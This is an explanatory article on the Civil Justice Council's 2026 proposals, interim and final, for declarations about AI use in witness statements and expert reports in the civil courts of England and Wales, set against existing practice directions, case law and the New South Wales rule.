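# The Civil Justice Council's proposed declarations on AI in witness statements and expert reports

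## Witness evidence in the civil courts of England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on 17 February 2026. The report covered documents that lawyers and experts prepare for the civil courts, and two of its proposals concerned evidence. A witness statement for trial would carry a declaration that AI had not generated its content, and an expert would explain any use they had made of AI. The Council's final report, published on 29 October 2026, kept both proposals in changed form. It also called for a new practice direction (a set of detailed requirements that supplements the main rules of court), as Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reported.

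Witnesses at civil trials in England and Wales give most of their evidence in written statements before they enter the courtroom. A solicitor usually writes these statements.

### Who makes the rules

The Council exists under the Civil Procedure Act 1997. Spencer West, a law firm, describes it as an advisory public body in its briefing *AI in the Courtroom* (2026). According to the Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, its statutory functions include keeping the civil justice system under review and considering how to make it fairer, more efficient and easier to use. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says the Council advises the judiciary, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee and the Lord Chancellor, who is the government minister responsible for the courts.

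In January 2025 the Council agreed to set up a working group on AI. Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, chaired it, and its members included representatives of the Bar Council and the Law Society, the professional bodies for barristers and solicitors. The group had to say whether the courts need rules on the use of AI by legal representatives, meaning the solicitors, barristers and other authorised lawyers who act for a party. At the group's request, the Council widened the task to cover experts' own use of AI. The task did not cover litigants in person, who conduct a case without a lawyer.

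Such a group's recommendations are not binding. The rule committee writes the Civil Procedure Rules, and Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reported that the committee would also draft the practice direction on AI. The Master of the Rolls, the judge at the head of civil justice, makes practice directions under powers that the Lord Chief Justice delegates, and a minister approves them on the Lord Chancellor's authority, as the Ministry of Justice's *196th Update* sets out. Sir Geoffrey Vos was Master of the Rolls when the final report appeared and also chaired the Council. Legal Futures described Birss, who led the work on AI, as the incoming Master of the Rolls, so he is due to hold the power to put that work into effect.

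The Council's remit covers only England and Wales, which share one legal system. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and civil procedure, so a new practice direction would not apply there. Criminal and family cases in England and Wales also have separate rules.

### The documents in a civil case

A civil case starts in writing, with the statements of case, which lawyers also call pleadings. The claimant sets out the claim and the facts behind it, and the defendant answers in a defence. A legal representative usually signs these documents, and someone must verify the facts in them. At the next stage, disclosure, each side shows the other the relevant documents it holds. The parties then exchange witness statements, and expert evidence follows. The Witness Statement Working Group (2019), which reviewed practice in the courts that hear business disputes, gave this as the usual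 order in those courts.

The statements in that exchange come from witnesses of fact, who tell the court what they saw, heard or did. An expert gives an opinion, and the expert report sets out that opinion with the reasons for it. An engineer, for example, may give an opinion on why a wall collapsed without having been there when it happened. One of the parties normally chooses and pays the expert, but Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules places the expert's duty to help the court above any obligation to that party. To verify a report, experts sign a different form of words from the one used by witnesses of fact.

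Shortly before a hearing, the advocates file skeleton arguments, which are written documents that outline their legal case and cite earlier judgments. Nobody formally attests that a skeleton argument is true. The court relies instead on the professional duties of the lawyer who presents it, including the duty not to mislead.

All of these documents are mostly text. Generative AI systems produce text, images or video in response to a user's instructions, or prompts. A solicitor could give such a system rough notes of a conversation with a witness and receive ordered, numbered paragraphs within seconds. The system might add a linking phrase or an explanation that is not in the notes. The Civil Justice Council distinguished this kind of drafting from what it called administrative uses, such as transcription, spelling correction and formatting, which add no substance.

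Generative AI can also produce hallucinations, meaning output that looks genuine but has no basis in fact. The best-known examples in court are skeleton arguments that cite judgments that do not exist. An opponent can expose a false citation by looking it up, but a false detail in a witness statement may be much harder to catch because often it can only be checked against the witness's memory.

### From spoken to written evidence

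Under rule 32.2 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party who needs a witness to prove a fact at trial must generally do so by oral evidence in public. In the older form of trial, which survives in the criminal courts, the witness first gives evidence in chief by answering questions from the side that called them. The advocate may not ask leading questions at this stage unless the court allows them, so "What did he tell you about the delivery date?" is acceptable but "He promised you delivery by March, didn't he?" is not. The opposing advocate then cross-examines the witness and may ask leading questions freely.

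Rule 32.4 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998, Part 32* defines a witness statement as a signed statement of the evidence that the person would be allowed to give orally. Under rule 32.5, the statement stands as the witness's evidence in chief, the first stage of their testimony, unless the court orders otherwise. At trial, the witness confirms that the statement is theirs and faces cross-examination almost immediately. Rule 32.11 lets the opposing advocate ask about any part of the statement. A judge can insist on hearing the evidence in chief orally, but the Witness Statement Working Group found that judges rarely do.

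When the parties exchange witness statements before trial, each side learns what the other's witnesses will say, which saves court time and makes settlement more likely. The exchange also means that the judge seldom hears a witness tell the story unprompted. A solicitor usually prepares the statement, typically by interviewing the witness, writing up the account and sending it back for correction and signature. Long before generative AI existed, therefore, the witness's "own words" reached the judge in prose written by someone else. Cross-examination can test the account but reveals little about how it developed, because legal privilege normally keeps the solicitor's notes and earlier drafts confidential.

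### Own words and the statement of truth

The main rule on the wording of witness statements is paragraph 18 of the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32* (PD 32), which applies throughout the civil courts. A statement "must, if practicable, be in the intended witness's own words". It must also be in the first person and, whether or not that is practicable, in the witness's own language. "Own words" and "own language" are easy to confuse. Kershaw (2012), in *In your own words*, pointed out that "own words" refers to the witness's choice of words within their language. Kershaw also noted that people sometimes use an ordinary word in a sense of their own. If the lawyer taking the statement substitutes the usual term, that might change the evidence, but leaving the word alone could mislead the court.

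"If practicable" gives the lawyer some latitude, which PD 32 does not define. Paragraph 18 does require the witness to distinguish what they know themselves from what they have learned or believe, and to give the source of any information or belief. The statement must also describe how it was prepared, for example through a face-to-face meeting, a telephone call or an interpreter. Software is not among the examples, but the wording does not limit the duty to them. The Civil Justice Council found no general rule on whether a lawyer may use an automatic transcription tool for this work, or whether the lawyer must check the transcript.

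Every witness statement must also end with a statement of truth, under rule 22.1 in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 22*. In the current wording, set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 22*, the witness first declares, "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true." In a second sentence, the witness acknowledges that contempt proceedings may be brought against anyone who puts a false statement into a verified document, or causes someone else to do so, "without an honest belief in its truth". Contempt of court can lead to prison. The courts added the second sentence on 6 April 2020, as New Law Journal's *The truth will out* (2020) reported, so that everyone who signed would have the warning in front of them.

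A lawyer may sign the statement of truth in a statement of case on a client's behalf, but the witness must personally sign the one in a witness statement. That declaration covers only the facts. A witness who honestly believes every fact in a draft that someone else wrote can therefore sign it truthfully, even if they would not have worded any sentence that way. The "own words" requirement is separate, and in most civil courts the witness signs nothing that specifically confirms it.

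### What PD 57AC adds

The Business and Property Courts go further. They are specialist courts for complex, high-value cases about commerce, property, technology and intellectual property. Pinsent Masons notes that they hear most large commercial disputes in England and Wales. Since 1 October 2026 they have formed a single Business and Property Division of the High Court, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Chancery Division* page. The division includes the old Chancery Division, the Commercial Court, the Technology and Construction Court and the Admiralty Court, according to New Law Journal's *High Court transformed in historic realignment* (2026).

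Their additional regime is Practice Direction 57AC (PD 57AC), which the courts introduced to keep lawyers' drafting from reshaping testimony. It applies to trial witness statements signed on or after 6 April 2021. It does not cover affidavits or statements for earlier hearings. Unless a judge directs otherwise, it also excludes several classes of case, including probate claims and disputes over the administration of trusts. An ordinary personal injury claim or a debt claim in the County Court remains under PD 32 alone. In the Ministry of Justice's 196th Update, the Master of the Rolls amended PD 57AC and many other practice directions for the move to the new division. The requirements below are those in force in June 2026.

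Under PD 57AC, a written statement takes the place of spoken evidence in chief, and the practice direction is meant to bring the discipline of the courtroom to the way solicitors prepare it. The appended Statement of Best Practice, in the Ministry of Justice's official text, starts from the view that memory is "fluid and malleable" and open to influences that a witness may not notice. It then sets out the lawyer's work on a statement step by step.

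Before taking any evidence, where practicable, the lawyer explains what a trial statement is for and makes sure that the witness has read the confirmation they will later sign. The lawyer then interviews the witness in person or by video, telephone or instant messaging. The lawyer should use open questions as far as possible and should not ask leading ones about important matters in dispute. The appendix defines a leading question broadly, to include one that puts "information into the mind" of a witness. The lawyer must also make as full a record of the interview as possible, date it and keep it.

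The lawyer may then take primary responsibility for the drafting, but the content "should not go beyond" that record. If there is a gap, the lawyer should ask the witness another non-leading question, not write a plausible sentence for the witness to approve. The appendix also calls for as few drafts as practicable, on the ground that repeatedly revisiting a text may corrupt recollection instead of improving it. If the evidence came from something other than an interview, such as a questionnaire or an exchange of emails, the statement should say so at the beginning and describe the process.

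A trial statement may contain only facts within the witness's personal knowledge. It may not argue the case or take the court through the documents. It must list the documents the witness looked at while preparing it. On important disputed points, it should state how well the witness remembers them and whether any document refreshed their memory.

In addition to the statement of truth, the finished statement then carries a signed confirmation from the witness and a certificate of compliance signed by the lawyer. The witness confirms that the statement contains "only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words", and that nobody has encouraged them to include anything that is not their own account. The lawyer certifies that they are satisfied that the purpose of the statement and the proper way of preparing it have been explained to the witness, and that they believe the statement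 complies with PD 57AC, paragraph 18 of PD 32 and the Statement of Best Practice. A litigant in person gives the witness's confirmation but needs no certificate.

The lawyer's certificate gives the appendix more force than its wording suggests. Most of the appendix says what a lawyer "should" do, often only "where practicable", but a solicitor who led the witness through the disputed events or invented details to fill gaps could not honestly sign the certificate. A judge can also strike out a statement that breaks the rules or order a new draft. Neither the witness's confirmation nor the lawyer's certificate mentions AI. Outside the Business and Property Courts, as the Civil Justice Council observed, the rules do not require the lawyer to make any declaration about how a witness's evidence was prepared.

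## What the Council proposed for witness statements and what it recommended

When the Civil Justice Council's working group began, the White Book, the standard commentary on the Civil Procedure Rules, contained little on AI. Its 2025 edition recorded that no specific guidance covered generative AI in witness statements, and said that the "own words" requirement "generally appears to preclude" any use of it in drafting. Another passage, which the Council also quoted in its interim report, said more cautiously that the rules seem to prevent such use "at least to the extent that it suggests any substantive content". The Council's proposal of February 2026 followed the first reading, under which lawyers and witnesses must keep AI out of the drafting altogether. Its recommendation of October 2026 came much closer to the second, under which AI may help so long as the substance comes from the witness.

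### From the working group to the interim report

At its annual strategy meeting in January 2025, the Council agreed to set up the group. Sir Colin Birss chaired it, with Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, as his deputy. The Council's project page also lists representatives of the two professional bodies and four members from the Council: a solicitor, a barrister, a lay representative and a specialist in digital technology. If the group found no need for procedural rules, guidance from the professional bodies would have to suffice.

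The Council's interim report, published on 17 February 2026, proposed declarations essentially only where someone uses AI to generate evidence and then asks the court to rely on it. Pleadings and skeleton arguments would need only to name the legal representative who took professional responsibility for them. Experts would explain their use of AI, and trial witness statements would include a declaration that AI was not used to generate the evidence.

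The working group's proposed wording for England and Wales came close to an existing Australian rule. The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires every affidavit and witness statement to include a statement that AI was not used to generate its content. The Civil Justice Council noted that Singapore's guidance allows people to prepare court documents with AI and does not require lawyers to disclose this in advance, while a number of American judges require lawyers to identify AI-assisted filings. The working group found no international consensus and decided that a full survey would be a poor use of its limited resources.

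### Three classes of witness statement

Solicitors prepare witness statements for many purposes besides trial. For example, a solicitor asking the court for more time may sign a statement about how the case has progressed. PD 57AC, the stricter regime of the Business and Property Courts, already separates trial statements from the rest, and the working group thought the distinction "a real one" in every civil court. The group divided statements into those not for trial, trial statements under PD 57AC, and trial statements in all other civil cases.

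The group saw no relevant difference between witness statements not intended for trial and pleadings or skeleton arguments. It thought no further rule on AI was necessary if the document named the legal representative responsible for preparing it, but left open whether naming the firm would be enough. It also offered an alternative under which lawyers would not have to disclose AI uses that generate no text, such as grammar checking and transcription, or that help to draft sections unlikely to cause trouble, such as a summary of the background or the procedural history. They would presumably have had to disclose any other use.

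The group found trial statements under PD 57AC harder. PD 57AC lets a lawyer lead the drafting but limits the content to the record of the witness's interview. The group considered a lawyer who asks an AI system to improve the grammar of that record or to put what the witness said in a better way. It acknowledged that lawyers might make the same improvements themselves, but thought that this would appear to exceed what PD 57AC permits. It saw hardly any role for AI in the substantive text beyond transcribing the witness's words. It therefore proposed that these statements carry a declaration that AI had not generated their content. The proposal covered only parties with lawyers, although PD 57AC also applies to those without.

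The group also worried about proof, writing that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or audio of the interview. PD 57AC already requires lawyers to keep a record of the interview, so this concern matters more in courts without that requirement.

The third class includes trial statements in ordinary County Court claims and in much of the High Court. Lawyers in these cases currently make no declaration about how the evidence was prepared. The group thought that extending all of PD 57AC to them was beyond its remit, so it proposed borrowing only the lawyer's certificate and limiting it to AI. An amended Part 32 would require the lawyer to add the same declaration about AI next to the witness's statement of truth.

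The proposals would have changed the most for the third class. For the first time, a solicitor in a County Court case would have had to certify something about how a witness's evidence was prepared. The certificate would have been odd, however, because the solicitor would have certified that no AI had rephrased the account, but not whether they had rephrased it themselves.

The interim report worded this proposal inconsistently. In the body of the report, the group wrote that Part 32 should require the declaration "if AI has been used, other than for transcription". Read literally, that would require only lawyers who had used AI to declare that they had not used it to generate content. The corresponding consultation question did not include this condition, so the group probably meant the declaration to appear on every trial statement that a lawyer helped to prepare.

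### What the lawyer would have declared

For both classes of trial statement, the lawyer would declare that AI had not been used to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's evidence.

The first four verbs mostly concern changes to the substance of the evidence. If a witness tells the solicitor, "I think the van was going too fast," and the draft reads, "The van was going too fast," the draft has strengthened the evidence by removing the witness's doubt. If the witness was certain and the draft adds "I think", it has diluted the evidence. "Rephrasing" is broader because it also covers new wording that keeps the same meaning. A solicitor who asked a chatbot to make the account read more smoothly could not have signed the declaration, even if every fact and every doubt survived. The group wanted the declaration to reinforce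 the rule on the witness's own words, so the wording mattered as well as the facts.

The group proposed to leave administrative uses of AI unrestricted, but it defined them in different ways. Its general definition included correcting spelling and grammar. Its proposal for PD 57AC exempted "non-text generating purposes", while its proposal for other trial statements exempted only transcription. The group asked consultees whether it had drawn the right distinctions and whether the term "artificial intelligence" was clear enough for a court rule.

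The lawyer would have had to make the declaration. The group stated this in the summary of its proposals and again when it described the amendment to Part 32. For statements under PD 57AC, it did not name the signatory in the proposal itself, and Reed Smith took a different view of that part. The law firm wrote in a client briefing, *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, that the declaration would turn the witness's own assurance into an express requirement.

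Lawyers can answer for the software used in their office, but they have more difficulty knowing whether a witness used AI at home before the first interview. The High Court encountered this kind of use in *Godwin v Godwin*, decided in April 2026, the month the consultation closed. Two witnesses told the court that they had written their own statements and then used ChatGPT for grammar, spelling and presentation. Reed Smith reported that the court could not be sure the words were still theirs and approached the evidence with caution. Under the February proposal, a lawyer in such a case could have safely given the declaration only after asking the witness about AI use.

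Three further questions in the interim report bore on witness statements:

- Translation. A witness statement in a foreign language needs a translation that the translator certifies as accurate. The group asked whether the rules should provide for translators who use AI, and whether parties might rely on publicly available machine translation if they named the tool and the other side could check the result. It also floated a version open only to lawyers, which it thought unduly restrictive.
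- Naming the tool. The group saw a gain in transparency if every declaration identified the software. It feared, though, that readers might then think responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool.
- Permission. The group suggested that a rule might help parties who had a legitimate reason to use AI and wanted to apply to the court about it. It accepted that they could already make such an application.

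### The consultation and the June update

The consultation ran for eight weeks and closed at midnight on 14 April 2026, according to the Civil Justice Council's *CJC consultation cover sheet* (2026). Respondents could choose which questions to answer and could ask the Council to treat their answers as public, anonymous or confidential.

On 30 June the Council published an update, which Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) quoted. The working group had found "a high degree of alignment across respondents" that existing professional duties were enough for pleadings, skeleton arguments and similar documents, but "different views" about whether the courts needed additional safeguards or disclosure for witness statements.

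The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) agreed that a trial statement should always be in the witness's own words and that AI should do no more than basic tasks such as correcting grammar or spelling, Legal Futures reported. It also acknowledged the danger that AI could redraft a claimant's entire account. Although it shared the Council's aim, APIL was concerned about a rule requiring someone to declare that AI had not generated the content.

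The update also showed that the working group had become less certain. Respondents repeatedly raised the witness's authenticity and personal recollection, and some feared that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that would be hard to notice. The group had treated a similar concern in February as a reason for a new declaration, but in June it observed that many of these worries overlapped with long-standing principles on preparing and testing evidence and were not new problems created by AI. It wanted to consider whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination already dealt with them.

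The group was still looking for a "proportionate and workable" approach, including whether any form of disclosure would help the administration of justice or merely complicate it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. On expert evidence, the group had already decided to move towards "proportionate transparency". February's firm proposal for witnesses of fact had become an open question by the summer, but Reed Smith still advised law firms to prepare for mandatory declarations. It recommended that they agree at the start of each case which AI tools witnesses and experts could use, and warn witnesses about undisclosed use.

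In *R v FGD*, decided in June 2026, the criminal division of the Court of Appeal considered a complainant's use of AI to prepare for cross-examination. The court referred to the Council's work and suggested that the police chiefs' council, the Crown Prosecution Service and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules might look at the same subject, Legal Futures reported.

### The October recommendation

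The working group's final report, *Use of AI for the Preparation of Court Documents*, published on 29 October 2026, recommended a declaration after all, but with a different signatory and test. According to Legal Futures, a witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement.

| | Interim report, February 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
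|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The legal representative | The witness of fact |
| Which statements | Trial statements prepared with a lawyer's help, under PD 57AC or the general rules | Statements given by a witness of fact; those that a lawyer prepares and signs fall outside, unless the lawyer is giving evidence as a witness of fact |
| What the declaration denies | Use of AI to generate content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence | That an AI tool "generated or influenced" the substantive content |
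| What matters | The use: what someone employed AI to do | The result: what AI did to the substance of the statement |
| What remains free | Transcription and, in parts of the proposal, other uses that generate no text | Any AI tool, if it neither generated nor influenced the substance |

The working group's reason for wanting a declaration had hardly changed since February. It wanted to "secure the integrity of the witness's evidence" and ensure that the evidence was in the witness's own words. Its doubts in June about existing safeguards did not outweigh that aim in the end.

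The working group stressed that the new test focused on "the result of such use, not on the use itself", nor on the particular tool. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, likewise reported that the declaration would not rule out any particular software. This fits the group's observation in February, about pleadings, that AI was becoming so much a part of ordinary legal software that people might soon struggle to say when and how they had used it. As that happens, a declaration about use becomes harder to sign honestly, whereas one about the result can still work when the software changes, provided the witness can tell whether the result is still their own account.

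The revised wording drops the five verbs, including "rephrasing", and adds the word "substantive". It may therefore allow a correction that changes a sentence but not the evidence, which the February wording would probably have covered. The revised wording is also broader in one respect, because "influenced" can apply to AI that contributed none of the words. Lawyers are unsure how much "influenced" covers, and some think it might include even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*.

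Having the witness sign the declaration fits the Council's stated aim of protecting the witness's own words. The witness is best placed to say whose words they are, is the only one who knows about a chatbot used at home, and already signs the statement of truth. But witnesses may know very little about what happened to their account at the solicitor's office, so the exact wording will matter. Legal Futures described a declaration that the statement had not been prepared with AI of the relevant kind, which would cover the lawyer's software as well. Carolino described a declaration that the witnesses themselves had not prepared it with such AI. The broader version would make witnesses answer for their lawyers' use of AI, which reverses the difficulty with the February proposal, under which lawyers would have had to answer for their witnesses' use.

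The exception for lawyers' own statements applies when a lawyer both prepares and signs the statement, as solicitors often do to explain the procedural history to a judge before trial. It does not cover a statement that a solicitor drafts for a client to sign, because the client is then the witness of fact and would have to make the declaration. A solicitor who attended a disputed meeting and gave evidence about what people said there would also be a witness of fact.

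This exception exempts some, but not all, of the statements that the February proposal exempted by covering only trial statements. For example, a client may sign a statement for a hearing months before trial to oppose an injunction. The February proposal would not have required an AI declaration on it. Neither Legal Futures nor Carolino mentions a limit to trial statements in the October recommendation, so on their accounts the client would now have to make a declaration. If the final rule also has no such limit, it will cover many more documents than the original proposal.

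### The other recommendations

The witness declaration is one of 15 recommendations, and several of the others advise against particular measures. The working group started from the position that legal representatives and their professional regulators should remain responsible for AI in court documents. It therefore recommended no general duty to declare the use of AI in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents, and no duty to name the tools, as Local Government Lawyer reported. According to Carolino, parties would also not need the court's permission to use AI in preparing their material. The group had consulted on requiring parties to name their tools and seek permission, but decided against both.

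The group recommended guidance and training instead of general declarations. It said that regulators, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Bar Standards Board and the Legal Services Board, should explore issuing joint guidance and make sure that compulsory training covers responsible use of AI, including any ethics training they may require of practising lawyers in future. The recommendation on joint guidance is soft, because regulators could "explore the possibility", as Legal Futures quoted it, and still issue separate guidance for each profession.

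The new practice direction would bring more immediate change to court procedure. The rule committee would draft it on what the working group called a "functional, risk-based approach". Local Government Lawyer described this as asking whether AI generated or influenced the substance of a document and what risk that poses to the proceedings. Much of the text would bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy, checking and lawyers' responsibility for what AI produces. It would also explain the sanctions judges can already impose, which range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

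The practice direction would also give guidance for particular tasks, including disclosure and the preparation of witness statements. Guidance on witness statements could help with questions that the short declaration leaves open, such as whether a solicitor may use AI to put interview notes in order. On disclosure, the working group saw no pressing need in February for lawyers to report AI use in their disclosure lists, partly because the parties seemed to be cooperating. The October recommendation on disclosure depends on a separate working group, which is reviewing PD 57AD, the practice direction that governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts.

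The Council also recommended that experts make a different kind of declaration, giving enough detail about their use of AI for others to test the evidence. It said that it and the rule committee should urgently consider guidance for litigants in person.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Council's chair, said the package keeps professional responsibility in place and adds "targeted safeguards where they are needed". That description is fair, because the new declarations would apply to evidence and most documents in a civil case would need no new statement about AI.

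### The rule committee's next steps

The rule committee has not yet turned the recommendations into rules. At the start of December 2026, no general rule of the civil courts required a witness of fact to declare anything about AI. Local Government Lawyer mentioned no deadline for the committee to produce a draft.

The committee can change the Council's wording or leave the declaration out. If it adopts the idea, it must decide where to put the new sentence. In the Business and Property Courts, witnesses already sign a confirmation that a trial statement is in their own words, and the committee could add a line about AI there. Elsewhere, a statement must already describe how it was prepared, for example in a meeting or by telephone. The witness signs that description with the rest of the statement but does not separately confirm that the words are their own. For these statements, the committee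 could add AI to the description or require a new declaration, either in Part 32 or in its practice direction. It would also have to say whether the duty covers statements for hearings before trial and AI that the lawyer used without the witness's knowledge.

Some judges are acting before the committee does. So (2026) reported in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that in early November a judge told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with the Council's recommendation.

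## The argument that evidence in a witness's own words needs a declaration

Before the rule committee adds a sentence about AI to witness statements, it needs a reason for the change. Supporters find one in the rule that a statement should be in the witness's own words. In their view, a written statement can properly stand in for spoken evidence only if the words on the page belong to the witness. Their argument has four steps:

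1. A judge decides how far to trust a witness partly from how the witness tells the story, including what they are unsure of and what they cannot remember.
2. If someone or something else rewrites the story, the doubts and gaps can disappear, even if nobody intends to deceive.
3. The judge sees only the finished statement and cannot tell whether this has happened.
4. Someone who knows how the statement came about should therefore confirm to the court that it has not.

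Suppose a tenant tells a solicitor, "It was a Tuesday, I think, because the bins were out. He said he'd sort the boiler, or look into it, something like that." A chatbot asked to tidy this up might return, "On Tuesday the landlord agreed to repair the boiler." The new sentence omits the tenant's doubt about the day and reason for remembering it. It also turns a vague remark into an agreement, which may be the point in dispute. The tenant could read the sentence, think it sounds right and sign it honestly. The landlord's barrister would then not know to ask about the bins or about "something like that".

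The Bar Council, which represents nearly 18,000 barristers, said in its response to the consultation that a statement with AI-generated content might not be in the witness's own words, or might contain factual assertions that the witness would not have made "of their own volition". The second problem is more serious, because a witness who has signed a statement will usually defend it in cross-examination.

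*Godwin v Godwin*, an April 2026 case in which two witnesses had used ChatGPT, illustrates the third step. According to the law firm CMS, two brothers disagreed about how to lay their father to rest. One brother and his former wife told the court that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words in their drafts. The judge did not have the drafts, so he could not check. Both statements called ChatGPT a "digital assistant", which the judge thought an unusual phrase, and he could not rule out that ChatGPT had contributed it. He knew to ask because the statements mentioned the assistant, and he might otherwise have had no reason to suspect its use.

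The fourth step does not follow automatically from the third, because a court could instead order witnesses to hand over their drafts, or rely on the opposing barrister to ask about them. A declaration costs less than a routine exchange of drafts, and it makes the person signing it first consider how the statement was written. But its reliability depends on that person's knowledge and honesty.

### The older worry about lawyers and memory

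English judges worried about rewritten evidence long before generative AI. Mr Justice Leggatt gave the best-known account of the problem in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, a 2013 High Court case between an investment company and a bank. He thought the legal system had not properly absorbed a century of psychological research on memory. He wrote that the research shows people rewrite their memories when they recall them, though they tend to think of a memory as a fixed record that slowly fades. He also warned that a vivid memory or a confident witness is not necessarily reliable.

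Leggatt thought litigation made matters worse. Witnesses often have a stake in one version of events. A lawyer who knows which points matter to the case usually drafts the statement, often long after the events. The witness refreshes their memory from documents, which may include legal arguments and papers they never saw at the time. The draft may go through several versions, and the witness rereads the last one before trial. By then, Leggatt thought, the witness's memory may rest more on the statement than on the original experience. He concluded that in a commercial case a judge should rely little, if at all, on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and should work mainly from the documents and known or probable facts.

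The Court of Appeal later limited the effect of this advice. In *Kogan v Martin* (2019), a dispute over who wrote a film screenplay, it held that *Gestmin* had not laid down a general principle and that judges must base their findings on all the evidence, including what witnesses remember.

*Gestmin* supports the second step of the argument, since Leggatt described how drafting can change evidence without anyone lying. It also weakens the first step, because if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, a judge who trusts a fluent witness and doubts a hesitant one may misjudge them even when every word is the witness's own. The first step is stronger if it is about what the witness knows rather than how they come across. A judge needs to know what the witness remembers, what they worked out later from documents and what they have forgotten. A rewritten account can blend these into one smooth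 narrative.

The Witness Evidence Working Group took up the problem in its 2019 report on the business courts. Judges there had complained of long statements that read like the work of lawyers, full of legal argument and commentary on documents. The group preferred to improve written statements instead of returning to oral evidence in chief. It proposed an authoritative statement of best practice, a fuller confirmation from the witness and a certificate from the solicitor. All three became part of PD 57AC in 2021. The practice direction also repeats Leggatt's description of memory as "fluid and malleable".

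Supporters can cite this history as a precedent for their fourth step. Judges could not see how lawyers had redrafted the evidence, so the courts required the people who did know to sign an assurance. But the same history weakens the argument in the Business and Property Courts, where witnesses already confirm that a trial statement is in their own words. A witness who had let a chatbot rewrite their account could hardly sign that confirmation honestly, so a declaration about AI would mostly spell out what the confirmation already covers. In the County Court, however, the declaration would be the first signed assurance about whose words are in the statement.

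### What the professional bodies wanted

The Bar Council supported the February proposal for all trial statements that lawyers help to prepare. It relied on the "own words" rule and on the principle that lawyers should not ask their own witnesses leading questions. It wrote that most of the relevant AI tools "are text enhancement tools and suggest what should be written". A solicitor who asks the tenant, "He promised to repair it, didn't he?" supplies the answer in the question. A chatbot that offers the tenant a finished sentence to approve may have much the same effect.

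The Bar Council also saw no "principled justification" for limiting the declaration to trial statements, since the same two problems can arise in a statement for an earlier hearing. This is a strong point, because judges often decide pre-trial applications, such as a request for an injunction, on written evidence alone, so cross-examination may never expose a change in the account. The Bar Council was less clear about how far the ban should reach. In one answer, it proposed to ban AI from the parts of a non-trial statement that deal with disputed or potentially disputed facts. Yet it wanted the same declaration on every witness statement, including those on uncontroversial matters only.

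The Bar Council saw no reason to exempt litigants in person from the prohibition, although the consultation concerned parties with lawyers. In a shorter public statement about its response, it described a declaration that witnesses would sign, the kind of declaration the working group recommended in October.

The Bar Council reached the opposite conclusion about documents that lawyers write in their own role. It noted that statements of case are generally not in the client's own words, so using AI does not replace the client's wording, and that the barrister who signs is already responsible for their accuracy. It added, when discussing skeleton arguments, that "AI" has no clear and workable definition and that the line between AI and ordinary research tools is increasingly blurred. A declaration on witness statements has the same problem, because the witness would have to sign a sentence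 containing the undefined term.

CMS reports that the Law Society agreed with the proposals for trial statements but wanted urgent guidance from the solicitors' regulator and the courts service. The Law Society suggested that, before any rule change, court guidance could confirm that AI "should not be used in the production of witness statements" and define what producing a statement with AI means. Carey reports in *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents* that the Law Society favoured gradual change over immediate amendments to the Civil Procedure Rules. It supported "straightforward and pragmatic" duties to disclose AI use, or to declare that there had been none, in prescribed circumstances.

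CMS says the Law Society agreed with proposals that covered only trial statements, and Carey does not specify what the prescribed circumstances would be. These accounts do not show that the Law Society shared the Bar Council's wish for a declaration on every witness statement. The confusion may come from the suggested interim guidance, which referred to witness statements without limiting them to trial. Under that guidance, people would have been told not to use AI, but nobody would have had to sign a declaration.

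The Law Society's reasons went beyond protecting a witness's voice. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, called for safeguards for accuracy and fairness that "build public trust in the system", according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Law Society calls for public consultation on use of AI in courts*. Those reasons apply to any court document, which may explain why the Law Society leaned towards more transparency about AI generally, while the Bar Council was content for pleadings and skeleton arguments to need no declaration.

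The Association of Costs Lawyers, whose members specialise in disputes over legal bills, went further still. In *ACL*, it asked for a declaration on every court document, whoever wrote it, about whether AI had generated or materially altered its substance. The association pointed out that a court or an opponent usually cannot look behind the signature on a bill of costs. It also knew of "numerous cases" in which solicitors had signed inaccurate bills prepared by unregulated costs professionals. Those cases show why a signature may not be enough, but they also count against the proposed remedy, because a solicitor who signs a bill without checking it might sign a declaration about AI in the same way.

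### The New South Wales rule

Courts in New South Wales already have a rule very close to the February proposal. It is in the Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, which has applied since 3 February 2025. Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued the note on 21 November 2024 and replaced it with a revised version on 28 January 2025, before it took effect. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted it for that court's own cases. In a report published in February 2026, the Civil Justice Council dated the note to "January of this year", which is a year too late.

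The note forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits (sworn written evidence), witness statements and character references. The ban also covers other material that reflects a witness's evidence or opinion, and material that a party tenders in evidence or uses in cross-examination. A separate paragraph forbids using AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's written evidence. The February proposal in England and Wales used the same five verbs.

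Each affidavit, witness statement or character reference must also disclose that generative AI was not used to produce its content, including in any of those five ways. Under the note, this is the duty of the person giving the evidence, which is closer to the Council's October recommendation than to its February one. Unlike the Council's proposals, the note also covers parties without lawyers.

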